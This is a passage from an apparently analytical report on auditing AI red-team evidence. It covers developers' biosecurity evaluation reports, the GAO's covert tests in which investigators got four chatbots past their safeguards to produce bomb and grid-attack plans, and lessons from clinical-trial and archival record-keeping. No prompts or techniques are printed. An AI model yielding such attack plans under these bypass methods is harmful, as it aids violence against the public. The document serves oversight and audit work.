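The study is small, and the three people who graded the reports had helped write the standard. They acknowledge that others could reasonably reach different judgments with the same criteria. Their choice of reports probably makes the industry look better than it was, since some companies had published no report for their flagship model or had included too little about these tests to assess. But they have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time, so the scores may understate what later reports contain.

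The study also excluded red-team tests. Kaur's review of public documents on frontier models found exact counts for only one harm rate, which suggests that red-team reporting is no better.

### What the missing details would have changed

Some of these omissions affect how readers understand the results. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests. The new model scored somewhat higher, but readers can learn little from that about how dangerous it is. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from published papers and found that the model had outperformed the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Expert performance is a natural threshold because a model that scores well below experts is unlikely to replace them as a source of advice. On the virology test, though, the experts answered a harder version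 than the model did, so the comparison overstates how well the model did relative to them.

The difference between those two versions also affected OpenAI's report. The virology test asks for help with problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used the version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader would have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1 in this field. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, in which they must find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure.

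OpenAI disclosed in its report that it had used the single-answer version. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have told readers it was departing from that advice, but it could have explained that an easier format might hide progress. For ProtocolQA, by contrast, OpenAI clearly explained that it had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones, which made the test harder and more realistic.

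In its report, Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. It said the questions covered specific steps toward a weapon but gave no example. Readers therefore could not tell whether the model had to recall isolated facts or plan a difficult process, or whether a good answer was a rough outline or exact instructions. The score is also imprecise because the test is small. If a model answers about half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 17 percentage points either way, even if the questions are a fair sample of the subject. A score just below a danger threshold would then be weak evidence that the model is really below it.

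Anthropic's report also described a controlled trial of whether the model helps people plan and acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues value such trials because they measure the effect on people and not only the model's knowledge. They add that a trial is weaker public evidence if outsiders cannot examine its methods.

### Whether misuse, security and competition justify the omissions

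California and New York let companies redact information to protect public safety, security and trade secrets, and companies reserve similar exceptions for themselves. Anthropic, for instance, has promised to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details". Reed and colleagues did not report the companies' own reasons for each gap, but they suggest that a detail might help an attacker, spoil the test or have commercial value, or that the developer might not have thought to include it.

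The risk of misuse justifies withholding some material. For example, a question about overcoming a particular obstacle in growing a pathogen could give an attacker a useful hint. But a developer can black out the pathogen's name and leave the question's form and difficulty visible, as OpenAI did in a 2024 publication on biological threats. The risk of misuse also cannot explain why a report omits the number of questions, the margin of error or the agreement between graders, since none of these would help anyone build a weapon.

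Developers also have good reason to keep a benchmark private, so that its questions stay out of training data. But a developer could publish one of the 33 questions as a sample, drop it from future tests and still have 32 to use.

An exact description of a safeguard, such as a filter, could help an attacker get around it. But readers mainly need to know whether the filter was on during the test, and attackers can often discover that a filter exists by using the product. McCaslin and colleagues note that a developer who reports only results with safeguards active can make a model appear less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a jailbreak.

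Competition is a more plausible reason for secrecy about elicitation. The instructions and software that get a model's best performance on a biology test may also improve a commercial product, so a rival could learn from a full description. The argument is much weaker for human baselines, many of which already appear in the papers that introduced the benchmarks. It is also weaker for details that a direct competitor already publishes. For example, Google published confidence intervals without revealing how to build Gemini, and OpenAI could have calculated its own.

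None of these reasons explains why developers do not state what evidence would have changed their conclusions. A developer that sets no such conditions in advance can explain away almost any score. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not say how a combination of results would raise or lower its overall assessment of risk. OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally. Reed and colleagues recognise that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, which is hard to reduce to a rule. They therefore suggest that developers publish a provisional list of results that would indicate a higher risk than expected, which they could revise as they learned more.

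McCaslin and colleagues propose attestation for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer gives the full information to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and prints that body's statement in the model report. For elicitation, the body could confirm, without revealing the testers' methods, that they had followed good practice. Readers would still have to take the details on trust, but they would no longer rely only on the company, which has a stake in the result.

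An attestation's value depends on what the outside body examined. "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that an expert read all 33 questions and every answer, or that the company gave a presentation. STREAM counts an omitted detail as reported if the developer withheld it as sensitive and a third party attested to it, so a report could earn a high score while the public sees little of the evidence. A useful attestation would list the records the reviewers opened, the ones they asked for and did not get, and any results they recomputed.

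## The US Government Accountability Office's covert tests of four chatbots

An outside body can also red-team a model directly instead of reviewing the developer's tests. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four produced information that GAO judged good enough to plan and carry out an attack. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is dated 16 October, and GAO published it on 18 November.

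### How GAO ran the tests

GAO chose the four platforms that ranked highest in usage statistics in April 2026. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly labeled the platforms A to D and reported the results only under those letters.

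The consultant Markus Brinsa describes the method more fully than GAO's own summary does. According to his *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), the investigators used individual subscriber accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from NIST, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, basing each follow-up on the platform's answers, and got past the safeguards with what GAO calls "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

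A fixed test set can miss weaknesses that improvised testing finds. A benchmark made up of GAO's prewritten prompts would have shown no problems with any of the four systems, yet an improvising investigator got an answer that looked workable from each one in less than 12 hours. GAO had decided in advance to stop each test once it had such an answer, or after 24 working hours without one. It cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

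Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the undercover account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible. Because the tested company controls the chat history, testers can lose evidence if they don't save each transcript as they go.

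To judge the answers, the investigators did their own research, visited places the platforms had suggested and interviewed experts, including a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies. GAO called information viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided", which does not mean that the attack would succeed. The investigators built no device and attacked nothing, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. They also found mistakes. One platform had put roads in the wrong place, and another had suggested a site where investigators found a physical obstacle (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

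GAO's checks were more thorough than most scoring in academic red teaming, where students or colleagues often inspect the answers. But GAO reached only one verdict for each platform, whereas a red-team dataset normally has a label for each answer.

### What GAO disclosed

GAO redacted specific results and information about the models to prevent misuse, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The table combines GAO's summary with the accounts of ABC News and Brinsa.

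| Part of the record | What GAO disclosed or withheld |
|---|---|
| System under test | Disclosed the four product names and the paid plans it used for Claude, Gemini and Grok; redacted model information |
| Prompts | Disclosed where the prewritten prompts came from; withheld the techniques that worked |
| Number of attempts | Disclosed that it ran one test per platform, that each took less than 12 hours, and when a test would stop |
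| Failed attempts | Disclosed that the prewritten prompts failed everywhere and that every platform's safeguards responded |
| Scoring | Disclosed its definition of "viable", how it checked the information and what kinds of experts it consulted |
| Results by system | Disclosed results under letters, with some details redacted; withheld which company had which letter |

The product and plan names do not identify the models, since a plan such as Claude Pro can give access to several. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether GAO tested a given system now on sale.

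The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold the successful techniques and the details of the plans, but a weaker one to withhold the model versions, particularly for models the companies have since replaced. GAO could have listed the four versions without revealing which letter belonged to which company.

The letters keep attackers from learning which product helped with which kind of attack. They hide little else from readers here, because all four platforms gave the same overall result, so readers still know that Claude and Grok, for example, each produced information GAO judged viable. If one platform had produced no such information in the full 24 hours, the letters would have kept customers from identifying and choosing it.

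### How the companies replied

GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their written comments in the report. Google said it continues to improve its models and that GAO had tested earlier ones. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it works to improve safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Mascaro reports that Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it could not verify it.

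According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses, apparently from GAO's test, and judged that three fell short of its current policy expectations. That is a failure rate of 0.9% per response. GAO judged the exchange as a whole and counted one test and one success.

Both counts could be right, because an attacker can assemble a plan from many answers that each look acceptable alone, and a judge who reads them one at a time will pass nearly all of them. OpenAI's standard may also have been too lenient, or GAO's too easy to meet. OpenAI also judged the responses by its expectations at the time of the review, which may differ from those in force during the test. To decide between these explanations, an outsider would need the full conversation, OpenAI's label for each response and the policy behind the labels.

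It is unclear whether the companies received transcripts. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, but does not say whether the findings included the conversations. OpenAI must have had the responses it counted, but it could have found them on its own servers once it knew which account GAO had used. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings, which suggests that it lacked something it needed, such as the transcript or the account name.

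The companies told GAO that they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring. To test this claim, investigators of similar skill would need to start a new campaign against each new model. Replaying the old conversations would not work, because the investigators chose each message in response to an answer that a newer model might not give. GAO could resend the prewritten prompts, but those failed the first time.

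### What four successes in four tests support

One success proves that a system could be made to produce such information at the time of the test. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". GAO also described its sample as not statistically significant. The Stochastic Parrot reports both statements in *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage.

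One test per platform is too few to estimate any one platform's failure rate. A system that fails against only one such campaign in ten would still have a 10% chance of failing its single test. The four results together are more informative. If every campaign had the same independent chance of success, and that chance were below 47%, all four would succeed less than 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.049). This is some evidence that campaigns like GAO's often worked against these products in spring 2026, but it is rough, because one agency ran all four tests and may have applied what it learned on one platform to the next.

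The results can't support a ranking either, even for someone who knows which company had which letter. GAO tested each platform only once, on one scenario. If the two platforms in the grid scenario had resisted for longer, the reason could have been better safeguards, a harder task or chance.

The most disputed question about such tests is how much danger a chatbot adds to what an attacker could already find. GAO states that the information was not new, but that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. However, the steps GAO lists in its summary do not include a comparison group. To measure the time saved, GAO would have had to give similar people the same task with only a search engine, then have the same experts judge both sets of plans without knowing which plans were made with a chatbot. An attacker who has to check every detail for mistakes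 like the misplaced roads also loses some of the time the chatbot saved.

If GAO published the complete transcripts, outsiders could check whether the information was viable and count the refusals. They still could not calculate a failure rate, rank the chatbots or estimate the added danger, because GAO did not collect the repeated trials or the comparison group needed to do so.

### Whether trust in GAO can replace a published dataset

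Readers who cannot see the transcripts have to rely on GAO and the rules it follows. Mascaro describes the project as a performance audit, which ran from December 2025 to October 2026. GAO's performance audits follow the US government auditing standards, known as the Yellow Book, which GAO writes. The standards require the evidence for every finding to be sufficient in amount and appropriate, meaning relevant, valid and reliable.

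Auditors must also keep working papers, the internal file of what they did and found. The file must be detailed enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand the procedures, the evidence and how the conclusions follow. New York's repealed duty to keep enough detail for others to replicate a test was stricter, because an auditor can understand an improvised conversation without being able to repeat it. Undercover work may also fall under different rules, since GAO has applied separate standards for investigations, written by a council of federal inspectors general, in earlier reports that included covert tests.

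Few people can open the file. Audit organisations that follow the Yellow Book must have an external peer review at least once every three years, and GAO's reviewers have included national audit offices from other countries. Reviewers inspect a selection of audits, which may not include this one. The US Freedom of Information Act does not cover GAO because GAO belongs to Congress. GAO's own rules for public requests exempt records of work done for a member of Congress unless that member agrees to their release. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised hearings on AI risks, where senators could question GAO about its evidence.

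The arrangement still gives readers good reason to believe the central finding. GAO sells no AI model, and inventing a result would damage its standing with Congress. It also named the companies and printed their replies. The companies had a strong interest in denying the finding and hold their own logs of users' conversations, yet none of the replies that Mascaro and Brinsa describe denies that the platform produced the information. The finding therefore has better support than a developer's unaudited statement about its own product.

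Trust is less useful when the dispute is about judgement. A careful and honest investigator can still define "viable" too loosely, or ask experts who overestimate what a beginner could do. Peer reviewers check whether the auditors followed the standards, and may know little about explosives or electricity. Checking the judgement would require a second group of experts to read the same transcripts and reach a verdict without seeing GAO's. GAO could arrange this without publishing the transcripts, then report how often the two groups agreed.

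Because GAO doesn't compete with the companies whose chatbots it tested, its covert tests also raise fewer questions about motive than a competitor's would. In June 2026 it emerged that Meta had tested rival companies' chatbots without disclosing it, and the purpose of the tests and whether they were authorised are in dispute. GAO's tests were covert too, but its report identifies who requested them, why, and how GAO chose the platforms. A company that tests its rivals might be looking for dangers, for weaknesses to advertise or for ways to improve its own product, and its purpose could affect which prompts it sends and which results it keeps. An auditor would therefore need complete transcripts as well as a dated record of who approved the tests, what the testers were told to look for and which results they left out.

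## Clinical trials: how medical data are recorded, inspected and shared

Drug companies usually run the trials of their own products, just as AI developers run most red-team tests of their own models. But medicines regulators can check a company's report by tracing a figure in it back to what a doctor wrote about one patient, then sending inspectors to the clinic to read the original note.

Good Clinical Practice, an international standard for trials on people, sets the rules for these records. Regulators and the drug industry write it together through a body called ICH. The European Medicines Agency published the current version as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Its principles and first annex have applied in the European Union since July 2025. A second annex, on trials that take place partly in patients' homes or use data from routine care, applies from January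 2027. The guideline divides responsibility between the sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, and the investigators, the doctors who treat the participants and record what happens to them.

### Before the first patient

The sponsor starts with a protocol, which sets out who may join, what treatment they receive, and which outcomes investigators will measure and when. The sponsor then registers the trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required the trials they publish to be registered before the first participant joins. Registration shows outsiders that a trial exists, so they can ask about it if no results appear. They can also compare the dated list of outcomes in the registry with those in the final paper.

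Under the guideline, the sponsor should also write an analysis plan and define in advance which participants an analysis may leave out. If the sponsor excludes someone, it should document the reason.

The PACE trial, which tested treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome in 641 participants, shows what can go wrong when researchers change their criteria. According to *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*, a critique of the evidence for those treatments, the protocol was published two years after the trial began. The researchers also changed two thresholds on a scale of physical functioning. They raised the highest score at which a patient could join from 60 to 65, and lowered the score that counted as recovery from 85 to 60. A patient who scored 62 throughout would have been ill enough to join and well enough to count as recovered on that scale. The critics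 reject the treatments that the trial supported, but anyone can confirm the overlap from the thresholds.

### From a patient's note to a published table

A source record is the first record of an observation, such as a nurse's note of a blood pressure reading. It should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, which trial staff abbreviate to ALCOA. The note should therefore show who took the reading, and the nurse should write it at the time. The current guideline adds that source records should be complete. Investigators should decide before the trial which documents count as source records and where to keep them. They should also avoid unnecessary copying, which can introduce errors.

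Trial software keeps an audit trail, a log of who changed which record, when and why. eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, part of the US rule on electronic records (21 CFR Part 11), requires the computer to generate the log and time-stamp each entry, and it forbids changes that hide the earlier value. If a nurse corrects a reading from 142 to 124, an inspector can see both numbers. The company must keep the log for at least as long as the record.

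EMA's guideline adds that nobody should disable the audit trail, and that a reviewer must be able to understand it. It also says the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data investigators enter, because the sponsor could then make changes that nobody would detect. The sponsor should alter an entry only if the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed beforehand. An audit trail controlled by one company is weaker evidence than two sets of records held by parties with different interests, though cryptographic proof that a file is unchanged can partly make up for this.

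The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires most companies to submit their data in common formats, developed largely by the non-profit Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC). FDA's *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER* lists these formats. One holds the observations as investigators collected them, another holds the datasets prepared for analysis, and a third describes the variables in both. FDA may refuse to consider an application whose data do not conform.

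Suppose a table in a company's report shows that 12 patients on the drug had severe headaches. An FDA reviewer can look up the 12 participant codes in the analysis dataset, then find the date and severity of each headache in the dataset of original observations. The reviewer can then go back to the form on which the clinic reported each headache. An inspector at the clinic can compare each form with the doctor's notes.

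FDA (2025) warns that if reviewers cannot follow this chain, their review of the whole submission may suffer. The submission therefore has folders for the programs that produced the tables as well as for the datasets. Reviewers have found the chain hardest to follow when a company has converted old data to a new format. The advice on traceability is not binding, and the latest edition of FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) lets companies use another approach that satisfies the law.

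The sponsor restricts editing of the data before the final analysis and before anyone reveals which participants received the drug. This is called database lock. Without it, someone who knew the results could correct only the errors that made the drug look bad. Changes after the lock should be exceptional. The investigator has to authorise them, the audit trail has to show them, and the sponsor has to report them.

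A retracted COVID-19 trial of the drug favipiravir shows why a fixed version of the data matters. When the editors of *Scientific Reports* asked for the raw data, the researchers sent several versions. None fully reproduced the published comparison of the patient groups, according to *Retraction Note* (Dabbous, El‑Sayed and colleagues, 2021).

Inspectors can check a trial's data because the sponsor and investigators agree beforehand to give them direct access to the source records, and participants consent to that access. The sponsor also keeps samples of the drug so that a laboratory can later confirm what participants took. If a sponsor stops a trial early, it must still prepare a report.

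### What patient-level data revealed at one journal

Journals usually see only a trial's paper, which gives averages for each group of patients. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, began asking for the spreadsheets behind the averages, with a row for each participant. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) assessed all 526 randomised trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. "False" data included copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and wrong calculations, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were serious enough that a journal would have retracted the paper.

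| | Trials | False data found | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient-level data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient-level data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The paper's breakdown by country gives 68 and 7 trials with false data instead of 67 and 6, which leaves the percentages unchanged.

These figures exaggerate how much the spreadsheets helped, because Carlisle did not choose the 153 trials at random. At first he asked for data only when a trial looked suspicious. In early 2019 the journal began asking routinely for data on trials from seven countries that submitted many papers. A fairer comparison covers all trials from those seven countries, with or without a spreadsheet. By the paper's breakdown, Carlisle found false data in 12 of 184 of these trials before March 2019 (7%) and in 50 of 126 afterwards (40%). Closer attention may account for part of the rise, and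 Carlisle acknowledges that his expectations about certain countries could have affected his judgement.

Carlisle could rarely tell whether a single number was true, so he looked for patterns, such as a sequence of values that recurred further down a column. One paper had gone through several revisions before he noticed such a sequence, and its authors then said that an uncredited medical student had invented the data. The journal had already published another trial when he received its spreadsheet of 536 rows. He found copied blocks when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight. Three trials from one research group shared some participants, with details such as age or weight altered. He discovered this only when he compared the three spreadsheets.

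Statistical checks on the averages would have missed most of these cases. In a properly randomised trial, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so differences that are improbably large or small are suspicious. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* describes how Carlisle's use of this check in 2012 led to an investigation and the retraction of 172 papers by one researcher. But in the later study, the averages in 61 of the 73 trials with false data were not suspicious by the threshold Carlisle used.

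Carlisle says the study's most important problem is that the "zombie" label was one editor's opinion. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that such checks can reveal errors and impossible data, but that only an investigation can distinguish fraud from honest mistakes. *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty getting universities to investigate. Researchers later published 24 of the trials with false data, mostly in other journals. Carlisle had called 15 of these trials zombies.

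Untrustworthy trials can also change medical advice. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites a review of 374 trials used in 18 summaries of evidence on pregnancy and childbirth. The reviewers judged 95 of the trials untrustworthy. Excluding those trials changed 14 of the summaries, including the conclusions or implications of six.

### Surgisphere: data that no auditor could obtain

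On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine in COVID-19 patients. The data came from Surgisphere, a US company that reportedly collected electronic health records from hospitals around the world. After other scientists questioned the data, some of the study's authors commissioned an independent audit. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, saying this would breach its client agreements and duty of confidentiality. The authors retracted the paper about two weeks after publication because they could not complete the audit, as *COVID-19 therapeutics* recounts. France's drug regulator had meanwhile stopped new patients from joining hydroxychloroquine trials.

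*Open science saves lives* describes a second retracted paper, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that relied on data from the same company, Surgisphere. Carlisle points out that, across the two papers, only one author had access to the patient-level data. The others wrote in the retraction notices that they could "no longer vouch" for the data's sources, which Carlisle calls illogical because they had never been able to. Surgisphere's database was also the source of an early preprint on ivermectin, in which 0.7% of treated patients died, compared with 18.6% of those not treated with the drug. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* links the drug's popularity to such publications.

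The lack of an audit was enough for the Surgisphere papers to be withdrawn, without proof that the company had invented any data. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer that denied an auditor access to its transcripts would have to withdraw the refusal rate it had calculated from them. An outside evaluator who has seen only the developer's summary cannot verify the underlying data, just as the co-authors who had never seen Surgisphere's records could not.

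### Study 329: different conclusions from the same trial

In Study 329, SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, tested the antidepressant paroxetine on teenagers with major depression. The 275 participants each received paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The paper published in 2001 concluded that paroxetine was generally well tolerated and effective.

In 2015 Joanna Le Noury, David Healy, Jon Jureidini and others published a reanalysis in the *BMJ*. They found that neither drug did significantly better than the placebo on any outcome specified in the original protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with the placebo, a difference that chance could explain. The favourable results in the 2001 paper came from outcomes that the protocol had not specified.

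The protocol and the company's internal report were enough to reveal the switch in outcomes, but reanalysing the harms required the individual patients' forms. The company had filed suicidal thoughts and behaviour under "emotional lability", which many readers would take to mean mood swings. When the team recoded the events, they found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour with paroxetine than the original paper had reported. GSK gave them access to about 77,000 pages through a remote viewing system, which made the work so slow that they checked the forms of only about a third of the participants. The original authors disputed the reanalysis.

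A red-team dataset could have a similar problem. If a developer used the category "policy tone" for an answer that helps with a cyberattack, only an auditor who read the answer would notice.

### How YODA and Vivli share patient data

Patient records are too sensitive to publish in full, so several organisations offer controlled access, which lets named, approved people examine them. The Yale University Open Data Access Project (YODA) has handled requests for data from Johnson & Johnson's trials since 2014. Vivli, a non-profit that opened its platform in 2018, does similar work for many companies, universities and research funders.

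Applicants name the trials they want, describe their research question and planned analysis, and list their team members. At YODA, Yale decides whether to approve the request, not the company that owns the data. At Vivli, the data's owner or an independent panel reviews the request. Approved researchers sign an agreement not to identify patients or pass the data on. They usually analyse the records in a secure online workspace and take away only their results, although some owners on Vivli allow downloads.

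By the end of 2015, researchers had requested data from about one in six of the more than 3,000 trials listed on YODA and two similar platforms, according to a count published in *JAMA* in 2016. Most proposals were for research on new questions, and few were to check a trial's original result. These figures are old and predate Vivli, but they show that making data available does not guarantee that anyone will audit them.

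Journals get a better response because they ask while researchers are still hoping to be published. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) followed up Carlisle's work at *Anaesthesia* by requesting patient-level data and analysis code for 68 trials under review. Researchers supplied the data for 59 trials (87%) but clearly supplied the code for only 24 (35%). For six of the trials, they then reported errors in their own manuscripts before the journal had pointed out a problem. Another group withdrew its paper without sending any data. Bramley did not check whether the results could be reproduced, so the study does not show how many errors remained. A government or large customer could use the same leverage by asking for red-team records before it approves or buys an AI system.

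### The same steps for red-team data

Each part of the medical system has a possible counterpart in red teaming.

| Clinical trial | Equivalent for a red-team dataset | Problem it would expose or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Registered protocol and outcomes | A dated entry, filed before testing, with the model version, types of harm, attack budget, success criterion and stopping rule | Redefining success after seeing the answers |
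| ALCOA source record | A transcript that the software saves as each answer arrives, with the tester, time and model version | Results reconstructed from memory or chosen screenshots |
| Audit trail | A log of every changed label, with the old label and the reason | Quietly relabelling harmful answers |
| Investigator's access to the data | Outside testers keep their own copy of what they sent and received | A developer deleting successful attacks |
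| CDISC formats | A common file format that links each published rate to single attempts | Totals that nobody can trace |
| Judges who do not know which treatment a patient received | Judges who do not know which model or safeguard produced an answer | Leniency towards the newer model |
| Database lock | A frozen dataset with a version identifier, made before anyone compares models | Corrections that favour one result |
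| Retained drug samples | A stored copy of the model, its instructions and its filters | A test that nobody can repeat |
| Inspection | An auditor who chooses which transcripts to open and compares them with server logs | A developer showing only its best records |
| Report on a trial stopped early | A report on every abandoned campaign | Publishing only the campaigns that found nothing |

Testers could still improvise their attacks in a registered campaign. Suppose a developer registers a plan for ten people to each spend 40 hours attacking one version of a model with its filters on. The plan counts an attack as successful if two of three experts judge that the answer would help someone carry out the crime. This commits the developer to 400 hours of testing and a definition of success. If it later reports on only 320 hours, readers can ask what happened in the other 80.

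Public registration would not suit covert tests like GAO's, because the entry would warn the companies. GAO could instead have left a sealed, dated copy of its plan with another organization and published it with the results.

Registering a study lets readers see where it falls short of its plan, as with Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). Navaie registered a survey of at least 30 alignment papers, with two people coding each one, but the published pilot covers ten papers coded by one person. None of the ten cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. Navaie does not expect better records to prove a system safe. Clinical trials cannot cover every kind of patient either, but their rules make claims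 about treatments easier to challenge.

Several of these measures would take a developer little effort, since software can save transcripts and log changes automatically. Independent custody is harder to arrange. In a drug trial, the clinic and the sponsor both hold records, so an inspector can compare them, but a developer that tests its own model holds the transcripts, the server logs and the model. In the United States, FDA can also enforce its standards by refusing to approve a new drug for sale, whereas AI developers generally need no such approval to release a model.

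### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A drug's active ingredient stays the same for as long as the company sells it, so results from a ten-year-old trial can still apply to what patients take today. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a model within months and change a filter overnight. If a sponsor significantly changes a drug's formulation during development, EMA's guideline calls for the results of any studies needed to show whether the body will handle the new version differently, before participants receive it. An AI developer could repeat part of a red-team campaign after each update. But while pharmacologists know a good deal about which changes affect absorption, nobody can reliably predict which changes to a model will open it to a new jailbreak, so a short repeat test could miss one.

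A clinical trial estimates how a treatment performs across a population of patients. A disease does not change in response to the published results, but attackers can read about a model's defences, try thousands of variations and share the one that works. Even a perfectly recorded attack success rate covers only the attacks testers knew at the time, so it could become obsolete the next day without any error in the dataset.

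Kaur draws another lesson from medicine, where doctors often measure a substitute for the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. The substitute is useful only if it predicts the real outcome in the patients concerned. An attack success rate is also a substitute, in this case for harm in the world. Good records can show that 30 of 500 attacks succeeded, but not how many crimes those 30 answers would make possible.

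The greatest difference between trial data and red-team data is who gets hurt if they leak. A leaked trial record mainly endangers the participant it describes, and removing names and dates lowers that risk while keeping the blood pressure readings a researcher needs. A leaked jailbreak endangers people who appear nowhere in the dataset. Removing the attack prompt and the harmful answer would reduce that danger, but it would also remove the evidence an auditor needs.

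A secure workspace also protects medical data better than red-team data. A researcher who remembers one patient's blood pressure can do little harm with it, but some jailbreaks are short enough to memorise and type into a chatbot at home. Trial participants can consent to inspectors reading their records, but there is no way to ask for consent from the people a leaked attack might harm.

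## Archives: keeping a dataset identifiable and unaltered over time

After a provider retires a model, the stored records may be all that is left of a red-team test on it. To check the published result years later, an auditor needs to know which version of the dataset produced it and whether anyone has altered the file since. Archivists face both problems with documents whose writers can no longer answer questions.

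### What archivists record

European archivists developed two principles in the nineteenth century. Under the principle of provenance, they keep the records of one person or office together and do not mix them with records on the same subject from elsewhere. Under the principle of original order, they leave the records in the order in which their creator kept them. Both principles preserve evidence that no single document contains. In an improvised attack, the tester bases each message on the previous answer, so sorting the messages by topic would destroy the evidence of how the attack developed. Order can matter even in a list of unrelated prompts. Zou and colleagues ran some of their attacks on the first 100 items of AdvBench, and a copy in alphabetical order would have a different first 100.

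Archives also document how they chose their holdings, and *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) recommends that machine-learning researchers do the same. Jo and Gebru interviewed archivists at the Hoover archives in California, where selection has four levels. A mission statement sets the topics, and a collection policy specifies what to collect and where to look. Curators then assess each set of documents for rarity, authenticity and value to future readers. Finally, staff review individual items and may discard any that are private or irrelevant. Committees make the decisions at the first two levels, and archivists record the decisions as they go.

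Red-team datasets rarely come with a list of rejected prompts and the reason for rejecting each one. With such a list, users could see which gaps were deliberate.

Jo and Gebru wrote about collections of language and images, not test results, and they see limits to comparing such collections with archives. Machine-learning datasets tend to be larger than archives, and full-time curators are expensive. Careful selection also gives archivists power over what is kept. That power is a greater concern in red teaming if the developer is also the archivist, because the developer has an interest in which attacks people remember.

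### What has to stay with the file

The main international standard for digital archives is the reference model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS), or ISO 14721. Its third edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a body of space agencies, wrote the model, but any archive can use it. "Open" refers to the open forums in which the drafters worked, so even a sealed collection of jailbreaks can follow the standard without making its contents public.

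Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* describes a model with three kinds of package. The producer sends the archive a submission package, the archive stores an archival package, and users receive a dissemination package. Testers could therefore submit complete transcripts, and the archive could give the public only dates and labels.

The archival package needs five kinds of information about the data. The table follows CCSDS's *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024), with invented entries for tests of a bakery's chatbot.

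| Kind of information | What it covers | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | A unique identifier, and how the project labels versions | Bakery attacks, version 1.0 |
| Provenance | Where the data came from, who controlled them, and what happened to them | Tester 07 ran the attacks; language model J labelled the answers; the archive took over on 20 March 2026 |
| Context | Why the data exist and which publications use them | A test before launch, cited in the bakery's safety report |
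| Fixity | Evidence that a file has not changed, and a log of checks | A checksum that only the archive can edit, last checked on 1 June |
| Access rights | Who may see or use the data | The public may see labels; approved auditors may read transcripts |

Four of these categories go back to a 1996 report on preserving digital information. According to the Texas Digital Library, the 2012 revision of the model added access rights.

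Readers also need to know how to interpret the data. CCSDS tells projects to write down what "everyone knows", such as a special value that stands for missing data. A note on how the testing program logged slow replies would have alerted readers much earlier to the problem with Sarkar's withdrawn finding. CCSDS wants projects to collect such details throughout the work, especially when one team hands over to another, because the next team may not know them.

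The third edition of the model also introduced preservation objectives, which are specific things a future user should be able to do with the data. A suitable objective for a red-team dataset would be that an auditor can recompute the published attack success rate without the testers' help. The archive can test this by giving the package to someone who knows nothing about the project.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

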